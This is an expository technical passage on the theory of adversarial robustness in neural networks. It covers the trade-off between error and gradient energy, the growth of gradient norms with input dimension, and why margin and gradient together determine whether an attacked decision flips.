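### A quadratic target and unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti use the energy formula to compare ways of training a network. Their setting comes from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, who had studied only accuracy. The network has to learn the function

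f*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B)

from Gaussian inputs, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace tr(B), the sum of the eigenvalues, makes the mean of f* zero. The learner sees unlimited examples without noise. The number of neurons m and the number of inputs d both grow, with their ratio m/d held fixed.

The 2022 setting assumes unlimited data, which rules out overfitting to noisy labels as a cause of steepness. Dohmatob showed in 2021 that when certain simplified, very wide networks overfit n noisy labels, their root-mean-square gradient norm grows at least as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors. Any loss of robustness in the 2022 setting must therefore come from the target, the network or the training method.

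A trained network's error is E[(f − f*)²] divided by the variance of f*, so a network that always outputs 0 has error 1. A network's normalised energy is its Dirichlet energy divided by that of f*. The variance of f* is twice the sum of B's squared eigenvalues, and its Dirichlet energy is four times that sum.

The networks differ in which weights training can change:

- In the fully trained network, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights a little after each example, changes all the input weights. The activation is quadratic and the output weights stay at 1.
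- In the random-features model, the input weights stay at random values drawn from N(0, Γ), where Γ is a covariance matrix, and training changes only the output weights.
- The neural-tangent model replaces the network by its linear approximation in the input weights around their random starting values. With a quadratic activation, it can fit any sum of terms (w_j·x)(a_j·x), where the w_j are fixed and training chooses the a_j.

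The fully trained network can represent xᵀMx plus a constant for any matrix M with rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues. The best M keeps the m largest eigenvalues of B and sets the others to zero. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that SGD finds this M in the limit of small steps and long training, because every other point where the gradient of the error is zero has a direction in which the error decreases.

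Suppose B has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1, and the network has one neuron. The target has variance 2 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 12 and energy 24. The network learns 2x₁² − 2, where x₁ is the coordinate along the leading direction. This function has energy 16 and leaves an error of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The normalised energy is therefore 16/24 = 2/3, and the normalised error is 4/12 = 1/3.

Training doesn't change the directions in a random-features model, so its success depends on whether Γ happens to suit the target. Dohmatob and Bietti measure this by the alignment α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖), where the norms are Frobenius norms and α is 1 if Γ is a multiple of B. As the number of neurons per input grows without limit, the error tends to 1 − α² and the normalised energy to α². A neural-tangent model also fits the target along random directions if it has fewer neurons than inputs, but it fits the target exactly if it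 has at least as many.

The table compares the models when there are half as many neurons as inputs. The activations are quadratic, the random weights have no preferred direction, and the eigenvalues of B are drawn from an exponential distribution, as in the simulations of Ghorbani and colleagues. The errors come from their formulas, and the energies from the relation derived below.

| Model | Normalised error | Normalised energy |
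|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0 | 1 |
| Fully trained with SGD | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| Neural tangent | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Random features | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |

Simulations support the formulas for accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues used 450 inputs and between 45 and 4,500 neurons, and found that the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves. Dohmatob and Bietti, also using 450 inputs, compared Γ proportional to B with Γ proportional to the identity for random features. For neural-tangent models, they varied the width from 10 to 1,500 neurons and used a million training examples to approximate unlimited data. They report that both error and energy closely matched the predictions.

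### Why error and energy add up to 1

In every row of the table, the two columns sum to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For the fully trained network, the sum follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

Suppose that training has minimised the squared error, and that multiplying the network's output by any positive number t gives another network of the same kind. Then t = 1 must be the best choice, and setting the derivative of E[(tf − f*)²] to zero at t = 1 gives E[f(f* − f)] = 0. The network's output and its remaining error are uncorrelated, like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, so

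E[f*²] = E[f²] + E[(f* − f)²]

A centred quadratic function (one with mean zero and no linear part) consists entirely of degree-2 Hermite terms, so its energy is exactly twice its variance. This holds for both the target and the network, so dividing the equation by E[f*²] gives normalised energy + normalised error = 1. In the one-neuron example, the equation before division is 12 = 8 + 4.

The trained network is flatter than the target because it fits only part of the target. This involves no mechanism specific to adversarial attacks. The result still shows that, under least-squares training, a better fit raises the network's energy by exactly as much as it lowers the error.

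But a network can achieve a sum below 1. Multiplying the output of the one-neuron network by 0.8 raises its normalised error only from 0.333 to 0.360 and lowers its normalised energy from 0.667 to 0.427, which brings the sum to 0.787. Half the target function, f*/2, has an error and an energy of 0.25 each. Both are lower than the trained one-neuron network's, though f*/2 needs three neurons.

The true limit for this target is

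√(normalised error) + √(normalised energy) ≥ 1

For every score, the square roots of the normalised error and the normalised energy add up to at least 1. This follows from the triangle inequality, because only the degree-2 part of a score can help to fit a quadratic target, and that part contributes twice its variance to the energy. Functions of the form tf*, with t between 0 and 1, reach the bound. Error and energy therefore do trade off, but less strictly than their sum of 1 under least-squares training suggests. A network with a normalised error of 0.01 could have a normalised energy of 0.81, whereas least-squares training gives 0.99.

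Whether error and energy sum to 1 also depends on the activation function. Dohmatob and Bietti state that they do for random features at any ratio of neurons to inputs, but their Theorem 5.1 supports this only for quadratic activations or in the limit of very many neurons per input. Other activations add higher-degree terms, which have more energy for the same variance. For the activation (t² − 1) + (t³ − 3t)/√3, a target that curves equally in every direction, and as many neurons as inputs, the theorem gives an error of 0.667 and an energy of 0.389, which sum to 1.06.

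The pattern fails for an activation that oscillates more. If the added term is a degree-20 Hermite polynomial with twice the variance of the quadratic part, the error is 0.75 and the energy is 1.375, so this random-features model is both less accurate and steeper than the target. The paper's conclusion that random features are always at least as stable as the target therefore fails at finite width, although it holds for quadratic activations.

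Two of the paper's formulas for quadratic activations are also wrong, and the errors hide the Pythagorean relation. Corollary 5.1, on random features, omits a term from Theorem 5.1 and would give an energy of 0.02 instead of 0.167 for the random-features row of the table. Theorem 6.1, on the neural-tangent model, would give 0.4375 instead of 0.625. Its proof uses a solution that is optimal when there are at least as many neurons as inputs, but with fewer neurons it fits some entries of B only halfway. This error vanishes when B is a multiple of the identity, which is the case Dohmatob and Bietti simulated, so their simulations could not have revealed it. They state the neural-tangent trade-off only for that case, but with the right solution it holds for every B.

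### The effect of large initial weights

The neural-tangent model leaves out the function the network computes before training. Dohmatob and Bietti also study "lazy" training, which keeps this initial function and adds a neural-tangent correction to it. By their Theorem 6.2, the lazy network has the same error as the neural-tangent model, but its energy is higher by the energy of the untrained network, so a large initialisation does lasting harm.

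By their formula, the untrained network's energy is about 1/‖B‖² times the target's, where ‖B‖ is the Frobenius norm. In simulations with 450 inputs, they compared a target with B = I/√450 with a much weaker one with B = I/450. The initialisation should add about as much energy as the target has in the first case, and about 450 times as much in the second. They report that the initialisation made the network less robust in the second case, as the theorem predicts, and had no effect on its error.

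The theorem can't be right for a network trained to the optimum. With at least as many neurons as inputs, the neural-tangent model has no error, so by the theorem the lazy network has none either. The lazy network then computes the target function exactly, so its energy must equal the target's, with nothing added. The mistake in the proof is to calculate the energy of the correction alone. The correction includes a term that cancels the initial function, so omitting the initial function leaves that term in the energy. A fully trained lazy network computes the same function as the fully trained neural-tangent model at any width.

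The simulations don't resolve the problem with the theorem. For quadratic functions, a small error implies an energy close to the target's, so a network can't have both an error near 0 and an energy far above 1.

Large initial weights can still do harm if training stops early. In an appendix on random features, Dohmatob and Bietti imitate early stopping with a penalty on changes to the output weights. They find that what remains of the initial function raises both the error and the energy, and that this effect disappears as the penalty goes to zero. Suppose training the weaker target's network removes 95% of the initial function's amplitude. The remaining 5% has 0.25% of the initial function's energy, which is about 1.1 times the target's energy. It also adds about 1.1 to the normalised error, so the network predicts worse than one that always outputs 0. An ordinary accuracy test would detect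 this damage, but not the loss of robustness described in Theorem 6.2.

### A perfectly stable score can be useless

The last row of the table shows the simplest objection to using the energy, or any average of gradient norms, as a measure of quality. A network that always gives the same output has a gradient of zero everywhere. No attack can change its output, so its adversarial gap is zero, as the proxy predicts, but its error under attack is still as high as its error without one.

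With squared loss, the adversarial risk is

A(ε) = E[max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (f(x + v) − f*(x))²]

For small L2 budgets, ε² times the energy instead approximates S(ε) = E[Δ(x; ε)²], which Dohmatob and Bietti substitute for A(ε) when f is nearly perfect. The triangle inequality shows how close to perfect f has to be:

|√A(ε) − √S(ε)| ≤ √(clean error)

The clean error here is E[(f − f*)²], without normalisation. The approximation is reliable when the root-mean-square error is much smaller than ε times the root-mean-square gradient norm. For the target with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, that product is about 0.49. To guarantee that the two roots agree within 10%, the root-mean-square error has to be below 0.049, which means a normalised error below about 0.0002. All the imperfect networks in the table have errors well above that limit, so the paper's trade-off is based on networks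 whose energy isn't a reliable guide to their error under attack.

In the same example, the first-order estimates of A(0.1) reverse the order that the energy suggests:

| Model | Energy | Clean error | Error under attack | Adversarial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| One neuron, trained | 16 | 4 | 5.10 | 1.10 |
| The target itself | 24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The target has the highest energy and by far the lowest error under attack. Its error stays below the constant's even at an attack budget of 0.5, which is half the standard deviation of each input.

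Even the adversarial gap doesn't follow the energy here. The one-neuron network has a third less energy than the target but more than four times the gap. This is because, under squared loss, an attack that increases a prediction's error from r to r + c raises the loss by 2rc + c². The energy captures the c² term but not the 2rc term, which is larger when the network is inaccurate and the attack is small.

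## How the gradient norm grows with input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the gradient norm to predict that classifiers become more vulnerable as their inputs get larger. For max-norm attacks, they predicted that the average gradient norm grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, while one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, or 49 times as many. An attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount should therefore increase the loss 7 times as much on the larger image.

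### One neuron with many inputs

The growth already appears in a single neuron that computes f(x) = w·x. Training usually starts from random weights with mean 0 and variance proportional to 1/d, so that the neuron's output doesn't grow with the number of inputs, d. If the variance is exactly 1/d and the inputs are independent with variance 1, the output has a typical size of 1 for any d.

The gradient of this neuron is w, and each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. Its L2 norm is therefore about √(d × 1/d) = 1, while its L1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. For normally distributed weights, the L1 norm is about 0.798√d, which is 44 for the small image and 310 for the large one. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.01 can move the output by 0.44 in the first case and 3.1 in the second.

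In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had predicted faster growth. They calculated that a max-norm attack changes a linear neuron's output by εmd, where m is the average absolute weight, and concluded that the change can grow linearly with d. The formula is right, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks like 1/√d under standard initialisation, so the change grows like √d. If m stayed constant, the larger image would be 49 times as vulnerable instead of 7 times.

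For an L_p attack with dual norm L_q, the gradient norm grows like d^(1/q − 1/2), where d is the input dimension. The exponent is 1/2 for max-norm attacks and 0 for L2 attacks.

It would be wrong to conclude that larger images are no more vulnerable to L2 attacks, because a fixed L2 budget allows less change per pixel as the image grows. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 gives a perturbation of L2 length 0.55 on the small image and 3.9 on the large one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the L_p budget grow like d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. The product of budget and gradient norm then grows like √d for every p, because 1/p + 1/q = 1:

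| Attack norm | Growth of gradient norm | Growth of budget | Growth of first-order damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | √d | none | √d |
| L2 | none | √d | √d |
| L1 | 1/√d | d | √d |

(The L1 row ignores a slowly growing logarithmic factor.) The authors justify this scaling on the grounds that it keeps the ratio of the image's L2 norm to the perturbation's constant. They concede that human sensitivity also depends on how finely a pattern varies across the image. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) similarly measures perturbations by their root-mean-square change per pixel, because this unit doesn't depend on resolution.

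### Deep networks with random weights

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks in Theorems 4 and 5. The derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise.

When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the products of terms from different paths average to zero, because the weights have mean 0 and are uncorrelated. At each neuron with n inputs, a path's squared term is multiplied by 2/n, the variance of the weight, and by 1/2, the probability that the ReLU is active. The mean squared derivative is therefore the product of these 1/n factors along each path, summed over all paths.

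That sum is also a probability. Imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing one of each neuron's n inputs at random. The sum for a coordinate is the chance that the walk ends there. Since the walk has to end at some coordinate, the sums for all coordinates add up to 1, whatever the depth, width or wiring of the network. The mean squared L2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1. If the walk is equally likely to end at any coordinate, each has a mean squared derivative of 1/d, as in the single neuron. (An output without a ReLU doubles these values but doesn't change how they depend on d.)

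The proof assumes that

- all weights have mean 0 and variance 2/n, are uncorrelated within a neuron and are independent between layers;
- each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights;
- every input coordinate has the same pattern of paths to the output, which matters for the L1 norm but not for the L2 norm.

Fully connected and convolutional networks meet these conditions at least approximately before training. Residual networks don't, because their shortcut connections have fixed weights. But *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) reports experiments on random residual networks in which the max-norm distance to a change of class shrank like 1/√d, as the same law would suggest.

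The theorem averages over random weights at a fixed input, so it applies to images as well as to the Gaussian inputs of the proxy. The mean square proves only that the expected L1 norm is at most √d. The norm could be much smaller if a few rare, very large derivatives dominated the mean square. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe their results as orders of magnitude. Their step from scores to the loss also requires that the network's confidence not change with d.

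Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is an exception to the law. By Theorem 11, pooling over groups of *a* values divides the gradient norm by √*a*, so a two-by-two pool halves it. Pooling the whole image to one value per channel would cancel the growth with *d*. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks of each design, those with average pooling were more robust than those with max pooling or strided convolutions. But their gradients after training were about ten times as large as the theorem predicts, so results for random weights may not carry over to trained ones.

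### Measurements after training

To test the law on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a convolutional network for each combination of image size and strength of PGD training, in which the network learns from attacked images. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters, and the filters covered similar parts of the picture at every size. The PGD attack had a max-norm budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

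After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, or about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Vulnerability also rose, while clean accuracy stayed the same. At each image size, vulnerability was nearly a linear function of the gradient norm, with the same slope up to 128 pixels and a slightly lower one at 256. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm should also grow like √d, but it followed a different pattern.

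The gradient norm still grew with the input dimension d after ordinary training. Light PGD training weakened this growth with almost no loss of accuracy, and strong PGD training removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the PGD training strength at which the dependence on d had nearly disappeared.

On the training images, gradient norms stopped depending on d even without PGD. This may only be because the network grew more confident on those images, which shrinks the loss gradient even where the gradient of the score stays large.

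### Copied pixels and leftover weights

Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could average the copies and then process the original small image. Its L1 gradient norm would then not grow. The growth must therefore come from the classifier and not from the task.

Suppose we replace each pixel with four copies. A random neuron now has four weights for the original pixel, each typically half as large as before. Clean images affect the neuron only through the sum of the four weights, which has the same distribution as the original weight. An attacker, however, can change each copy separately, so the gain is the sum of the four weights' absolute values, typically twice as much as before. All the extra vulnerability comes from making the copies differ, which never happens in a clean image.

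Training can leave one component of the weights at its random starting values, which helps to answer the objection that trained weights aren't random. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks in which gradient descent changes only the input weights. Each update is a combination of training inputs, so if those inputs all lie in a subspace, training can't change the component of the weights orthogonal to it.

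Suppose the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused, and k of the m neurons are active at a given input. With high probability, the part of the gradient orthogonal to the data at that input has an L2 norm of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). For CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, 63 of every 64 dimensions are unused, so with half the neurons active the bound is about 0.5, however long training lasts. This part of the gradient is random and spreads over all the pixels, so its L1 norm grows like √d, and the √d law still holds after training in this simple setting.

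Ordinary images lie close to a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 images with more detailed ones, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes at 256 pixels per side and at reduced sizes. Vulnerability depended on d in essentially the same way. The extra detail helped PGD training, which balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this balance had been the same at every size.

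### Batch normalisation and weight decay

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) object that the networks in the 2019 experiments used batch normalisation, which makes networks less robust. They also argue that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension, because weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) removes the relationship.

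They enlarged MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, from 28 pixels per side to 56, 84 and 112, again by copying pixels. In a linear model without weight decay, the loss under a max-norm attack of 0.1 grew by factors of 2.4, 4.2 and 6.0, compared with predicted factors of 2, 3 and 4. With weight decay, the loss stayed within 6% of its value for the original images.

Batch normalisation can't be the only cause of the growth in gradient norm. A small ReLU network with batch normalisation had 22.9% accuracy under attack at 28 pixels and 6.1% at 84, but without it, accuracy still fell from 66.7% to 47.6%.

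The weight-decay result is stronger, although it depends on how the penalty changes with image size. If each pixel has b² copies, a network can compute the same score with weights b² times smaller, which also makes the sum of their squares b² times smaller. To have the same effect, the penalty must then grow by a factor of b², in proportion to d. Galloway and colleagues used penalties of 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.05 for the three enlarged sizes, which roughly follow this rule, but none for the original images, so their comparison with the original size mixes the effect of image size with that of weight decay. The comparison between enlarged sizes is fairer, and the ReLU network without batch normalisation had 87.9% accuracy under attack at both 56 and 84 pixels.

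These results fit the leftover-weights explanation, since weight decay shrinks the parts of the weights that the data don't use. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a large enough weight penalty, or smaller initial weights, makes their networks more robust in the unused directions. The √d law is therefore best understood as an effect of standard initialisation that persists when nothing in training removes it.

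### Later tests on larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side. The networks covered four architectures, either undefended or with one of three defences. For each network, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbations that caused errors and recorded the size sufficient to cause errors on 90% of the images.

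If the margin stays the same, the √d law predicts that the change per pixel needed to cause an error falls by a factor of 6.25 from the smallest images to the largest. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by factors of about 2.4 for food, 3.9 for seeds and 4.8 for AI-generated images. Among undefended networks on the food and AI-generated images, the factor ranged from 2.6 to 11.5. Larger images were consistently easier to attack, but no single exponent describes the results. This is unsurprising, because the experiment measured distances to an error, which depend on margins as well as gradients, and the theorem does not cover some of the networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the networks, the data or high-dimensional geometry.

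*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compares attacks on CIFAR images before and after they are enlarged to 384 pixels per side for a vision transformer, a type of network that the 2019 theorems don't cover. The attacks were more effective on the enlarged images, where the attacker can vary many more pixels independently.

Higher resolution can also help the defender. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that defended networks were more robust on larger CIFAR-100 and ImageNet inputs when the budget was small, but that their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks robustly trained on images of 224 pixels per side. With a max-norm budget of 4/255, one large network's accuracy under attack rose from 56.1% at 224 pixels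 to 57.3% at 256. With a budget of 8/255, it fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320.

These networks kept the same weights at every test size, so their results don't test a law about networks initialised for each size. The results still show that the law alone can't predict accuracy under attack, because clean accuracy also changes with image size. It rose from 75.9% at 224 pixels to 77.2% at 320, and at small attack budgets this gain outweighed the extra freedom the larger image gave the attacker.

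## Why a change in score is not a change in decision

An attack causes an error only if it pushes the score across zero. The average gradient norm measures how fast an attacker can move the score, but not how far the score is from zero. A score of 50 can drop by 40 without changing the predicted class, while a score of 0.01 changes sign after a drop of 0.02.

### The score has no fixed unit

Multiplying f by 10 makes the gradient 10 times as long at every input, so the average gradient norm is also 10 times as large. But the sign of the score stays the same at every input, attacked or not, so the same attacks succeed as before. Likewise, dividing f by 10 would lower the proxy without making the classifier more robust.

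Networks can differ in scale without anyone intending it. In a ReLU network with eight layers and no constant terms, making every weight a third larger multiplies the score by about 10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the weights changes the cross-entropy, and therefore the damage they measure, without changing any decision.

Rescaling the score f also changes the average norm of the loss gradient, even though the decisions stay the same. Suppose an input has a score of 1 and a score gradient of norm 1. If the classifier is right about this input, the logistic loss has a gradient of norm 0.27, which falls to 0.0005 when we multiply f by 10. If the classifier is wrong, the norm rises from 0.73 to 10. For a classifier with only these two kinds of input, multiplying f by 10 raises the average norm from 0.29 to 0.50 if the classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, but lowers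 it from 0.27 to 0.10 if it is wrong on 1%.

This is compatible with the near-functional relation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between loss gradients and vulnerability. Their networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a loss, which probably kept the scores of similarly accurate networks on similar scales. Even so, the error on test images kept falling during training, while the cross-entropy on the same images rose from about the 40th epoch (pass through the training data). They warn against treating damage to either loss or accuracy as damage to the other.

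Finlay and Oberman describe a practical case in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. A network can divide its scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. One form of the defence called defensive distillation raises the temperature, which makes the gradients smaller. But it also pushes all the probabilities towards the same value, so a smaller change is enough to reorder them.

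In regression, the target fixes the scale of the output, because a network that doubles its outputs gives wrong answers. Dohmatob and Bietti can therefore compare a network's energy with that of the target function. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, instead assume that a model's typical output has a fixed size. They measure sensitivity at an input as the input's length times the L2 norm of the gradient. This measure, which they call scale-invariant, does not depend on the units of the input, but multiplying the output by 10 still multiplies the sensitivity by 10.

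### The flip probability of a linear classifier

For a linear score and Gaussian inputs, the share of inputs whose class an attacker can change has an exact formula. If f(x) = w·x, the score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. An attacker can move it by up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction, so the class can change wherever the score is closer to zero than that. The share of such inputs is

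2Φ(ε‖w‖∗ / ‖w‖₂) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Multiplying w by 10 changes both norms equally and leaves the share unchanged.

For max-norm attacks, the share depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates, a budget of 0.01 and weights of total L2 norm 1, the results are:

| Weights | Average gradient norm | Share of inputs flipped |
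|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 0.8% |
| Random normal weights | 44 | 34% |
| Equal weights | 55 | 42% |

The proxy ranks these three classifiers correctly because their scores all have the same standard deviation. Even then, the share of flipped decisions doesn't stay proportional to the proxy, since it can't exceed 100%. With random weights, the average gradient norm is 7 times as large on a 224 by 224 pixel image as on the small image, but the share only rises from 34% to 99.8%.

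For L2 attacks, ‖w‖∗ and ‖w‖₂ are the same, so the share of inputs that can be flipped is 2Φ(ε) − 1 for every linear classifier of this form. This share does not depend on the proxy, ‖w‖₂, which can take any positive value. Here, a perturbation 1% as long as a typical input corresponds to an ε of about 0.55, which is enough to flip 42% of inputs.

Adding a constant to the score changes the share of inputs an attacker can flip but not the gradient. Suppose the weights are equal and have a total L2 norm of 1, as in the last row of the table, and let f(x) = w·x − 2. The average gradient norm is still 55, but the flipped share falls from 42% to 6.9% because few inputs now have scores near zero. This classifier assigns only 2.3% of inputs to the positive class, and an attacker can flip 77% of those, compared with 5.3% of inputs in the other class.

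### Dividing the margin by the gradient

The obvious repair is to divide the margin by the gradient norm:

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖∗

The ratio of |f(x)| to the dual norm of the gradient stays the same when f is multiplied by a nonzero constant. For a linear score, this ratio is the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in the attacker's norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that norm duality gives both this distance and the best first-order attack. If a linear score is 1 at x and its gradient is (3, −4), the boundary is 0.2 away for an L2 attacker and about 0.14 away for a max-norm attacker.

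With more than two classes, each rival class has its own ratio, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's, divided by the norm of the difference between the gradients of those scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the numerator as the distance to cover and the denominator as the speed. For a linear model, the class with the smallest ratio is the easiest to reach.

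MALT uses this ratio to improve AutoAttack, whose targeted attacks try the nine rival classes with the highest scores. It computes the ratio for the top 100 classes and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. On robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on several more, and it ran about five times as fast. For two ImageNet photographs, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score. The ratio was therefore a better guide to a nearby boundary than the score gap.

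In some networks, the margin alone may be enough to rank inputs by distance to the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that, in many robustly trained networks, images with small score gaps also tend to be close to the boundary. The paper calls this property margin consistency and uses it to identify fragile decisions without running an attack on each image. We would expect this property if the gradient norm varied little from image to image. Margin consistency concerns the order of images within one network, so it doesn't justify comparing margins between networks with different scales.

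For a nonlinear score, the ratio is only a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, and curvature between the input and the boundary can make it too large or too small. For example, the score f(x) = x₁³ has the same boundary as x₁, but its ratio is |x₁|/3, a third of the true distance at every input. Multiplying the score by a positive constant does not change the ratio, but other changes that preserve the sign of the score can change it.

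Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turn the ratio into a guarantee by replacing the gradient norm at x with M(R), the local Lipschitz constant within distance R of x. With two classes, no perturbation smaller than

min(|f(x)| / M(R), R)

can change the class. The score has to change by |f(x)| to reach zero, which takes a distance of at least |f(x)|/M(R). The second term is there because the bound on the slope holds only within distance R. One can then choose the R that gives the best guarantee. For linear classifiers, the guarantee equals the true distance.

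For example, let f(x) = x₁² − 1, whose boundary is at x₁ = ±1. At x₁ = 0.2 the score is −0.96 and the slope is 0.4, so the first-order ratio is 0.96/0.4 = 2.4, but the true distance to the boundary is 0.8. Within distance R of this point, the slope can reach 2(0.2 + R), so the decision is guaranteed not to change within the smaller of R and 0.96/(2(0.2 + R)). This guarantee is largest at R = 0.6, where it equals 0.6.

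A global Lipschitz constant would give a weaker guarantee, for the reason the ramp illustrated. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. However, M(R) is hard to compute. They derive bounds for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and note that the computation required increases rapidly with more layers.

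Finlay and Oberman need only the gradient at x and one constant for the whole model, the largest error of the linear approximation over perturbations of size ε. They subtract this constant from the margin and divide by the gradient norm. If the result is at least ε, no perturbation smaller than ε can cause a misclassification. In the example, the result is exactly 0.8. For real networks, they have to estimate the constant from samples, so the result is not a strict guarantee.

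Both methods show that a small gradient is of little use without a large margin. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses margins and Lipschitz constants together to count the images whose classification an attacker might be able to change. It finds that training methods that give more weight to some attacked images than to others leave many images with margins close to zero, more than ordinary adversarial training does. It identifies these small margins as a cause of the methods' vulnerability.

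### What an average distance can hide

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines a classifier's robustness over a dataset as the average distance from the inputs to the decision boundary. This definition needs no labels, but it makes a classifier that always gives the same answer infinitely robust. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) tries to avoid this by counting the distance as negative for misclassified inputs. If a constant classifier gets some inputs right and others wrong, the average then mixes plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined.

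Distant inputs can also offset vulnerable ones in an average. Suppose every input of one classifier is 0.2 from the decision boundary, while another classifier has half its inputs at 0.05 and half at 0.95. The second has the higher average distance, 0.5 against 0.2, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the decision on half of its inputs and on none of the first classifier's.

The vulnerable inputs may belong mostly to one group. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) plots boundary distances for each class and for each group defined by sensitive attributes, next to the mean over classes. It estimates these distances with the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, so the estimates are upper bounds on the true distances.

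Averaging the first-order ratio creates another problem, because the ratio is very large wherever the gradient is close to zero. For f(x) = x₁² − 1 and Gaussian inputs, the true average distance to the boundary is about 0.54, but the average ratio is infinite because of inputs near x₁ = 0, even though these are at most 1 from the boundary. The share of inputs with a ratio below ε is a better summary, since it directly estimates the share of decisions that flip and very large ratios can't distort it.

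### The gradient norm adds up every threshold

Classification uses the threshold 0, but any other threshold t on the score would give a different classifier with its own boundary. Geometrically, the average gradient norm adds up the sizes of the boundaries for all values of t, so it can't determine how many decisions flip at the threshold 0.

To see this, take one input and consider the lowest and highest scores that an attacker can reach from it. The attacker can carry the input across a threshold t exactly when t lies between them. The total length of the thresholds within reach is therefore the highest score minus the lowest. Averaging over inputs gives

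E[highest − lowest reachable score] = ∫ P(an attacker can cross t) dt

This holds for any budget, norm and input distribution. If we plot the crossing probability against t, the average range of the score is the area under the curve, and the share of inputs that change class is the curve's height at t = 0. The average range doesn't determine this share, because curves with the same area can have different heights at t = 0.

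For small L2 budgets this becomes the co-area formula. The Gaussian perimeter of a region is the Gaussian probability of a thin shell just outside it, divided by the shell's thickness, in the limit as the thickness goes to zero. A stretch of boundary therefore counts for more where inputs are dense. Schrott (2026), in *Couplings Farthest from the Independent Gaussian*, uses the formula in a form that for smooth scores reads

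E[‖∇f(x)‖₂] = ∫ Per(f > t) dt

where Per(f > t) is the Gaussian perimeter of the region in which the score exceeds t. For the score x₁, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at distance |t| from the origin, and its perimeter is the standard normal density at t. The densities integrate to 1, which is indeed the gradient norm. For 10x₁, the same boundaries are spread over a range of thresholds 10 times as wide, so the integral is 10. The perimeter at t = 0 is 0.399 for both.

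For max-norm attacks, each piece of boundary must be weighted by the L1 norm of its unit normal, which lies between 1 and √d. *Approximation and relaxation of perimeter in the Wiener space* (2011) extends the formula to include weights. In the linear example with equal coefficients, every piece of every boundary has the maximum weight of 55.

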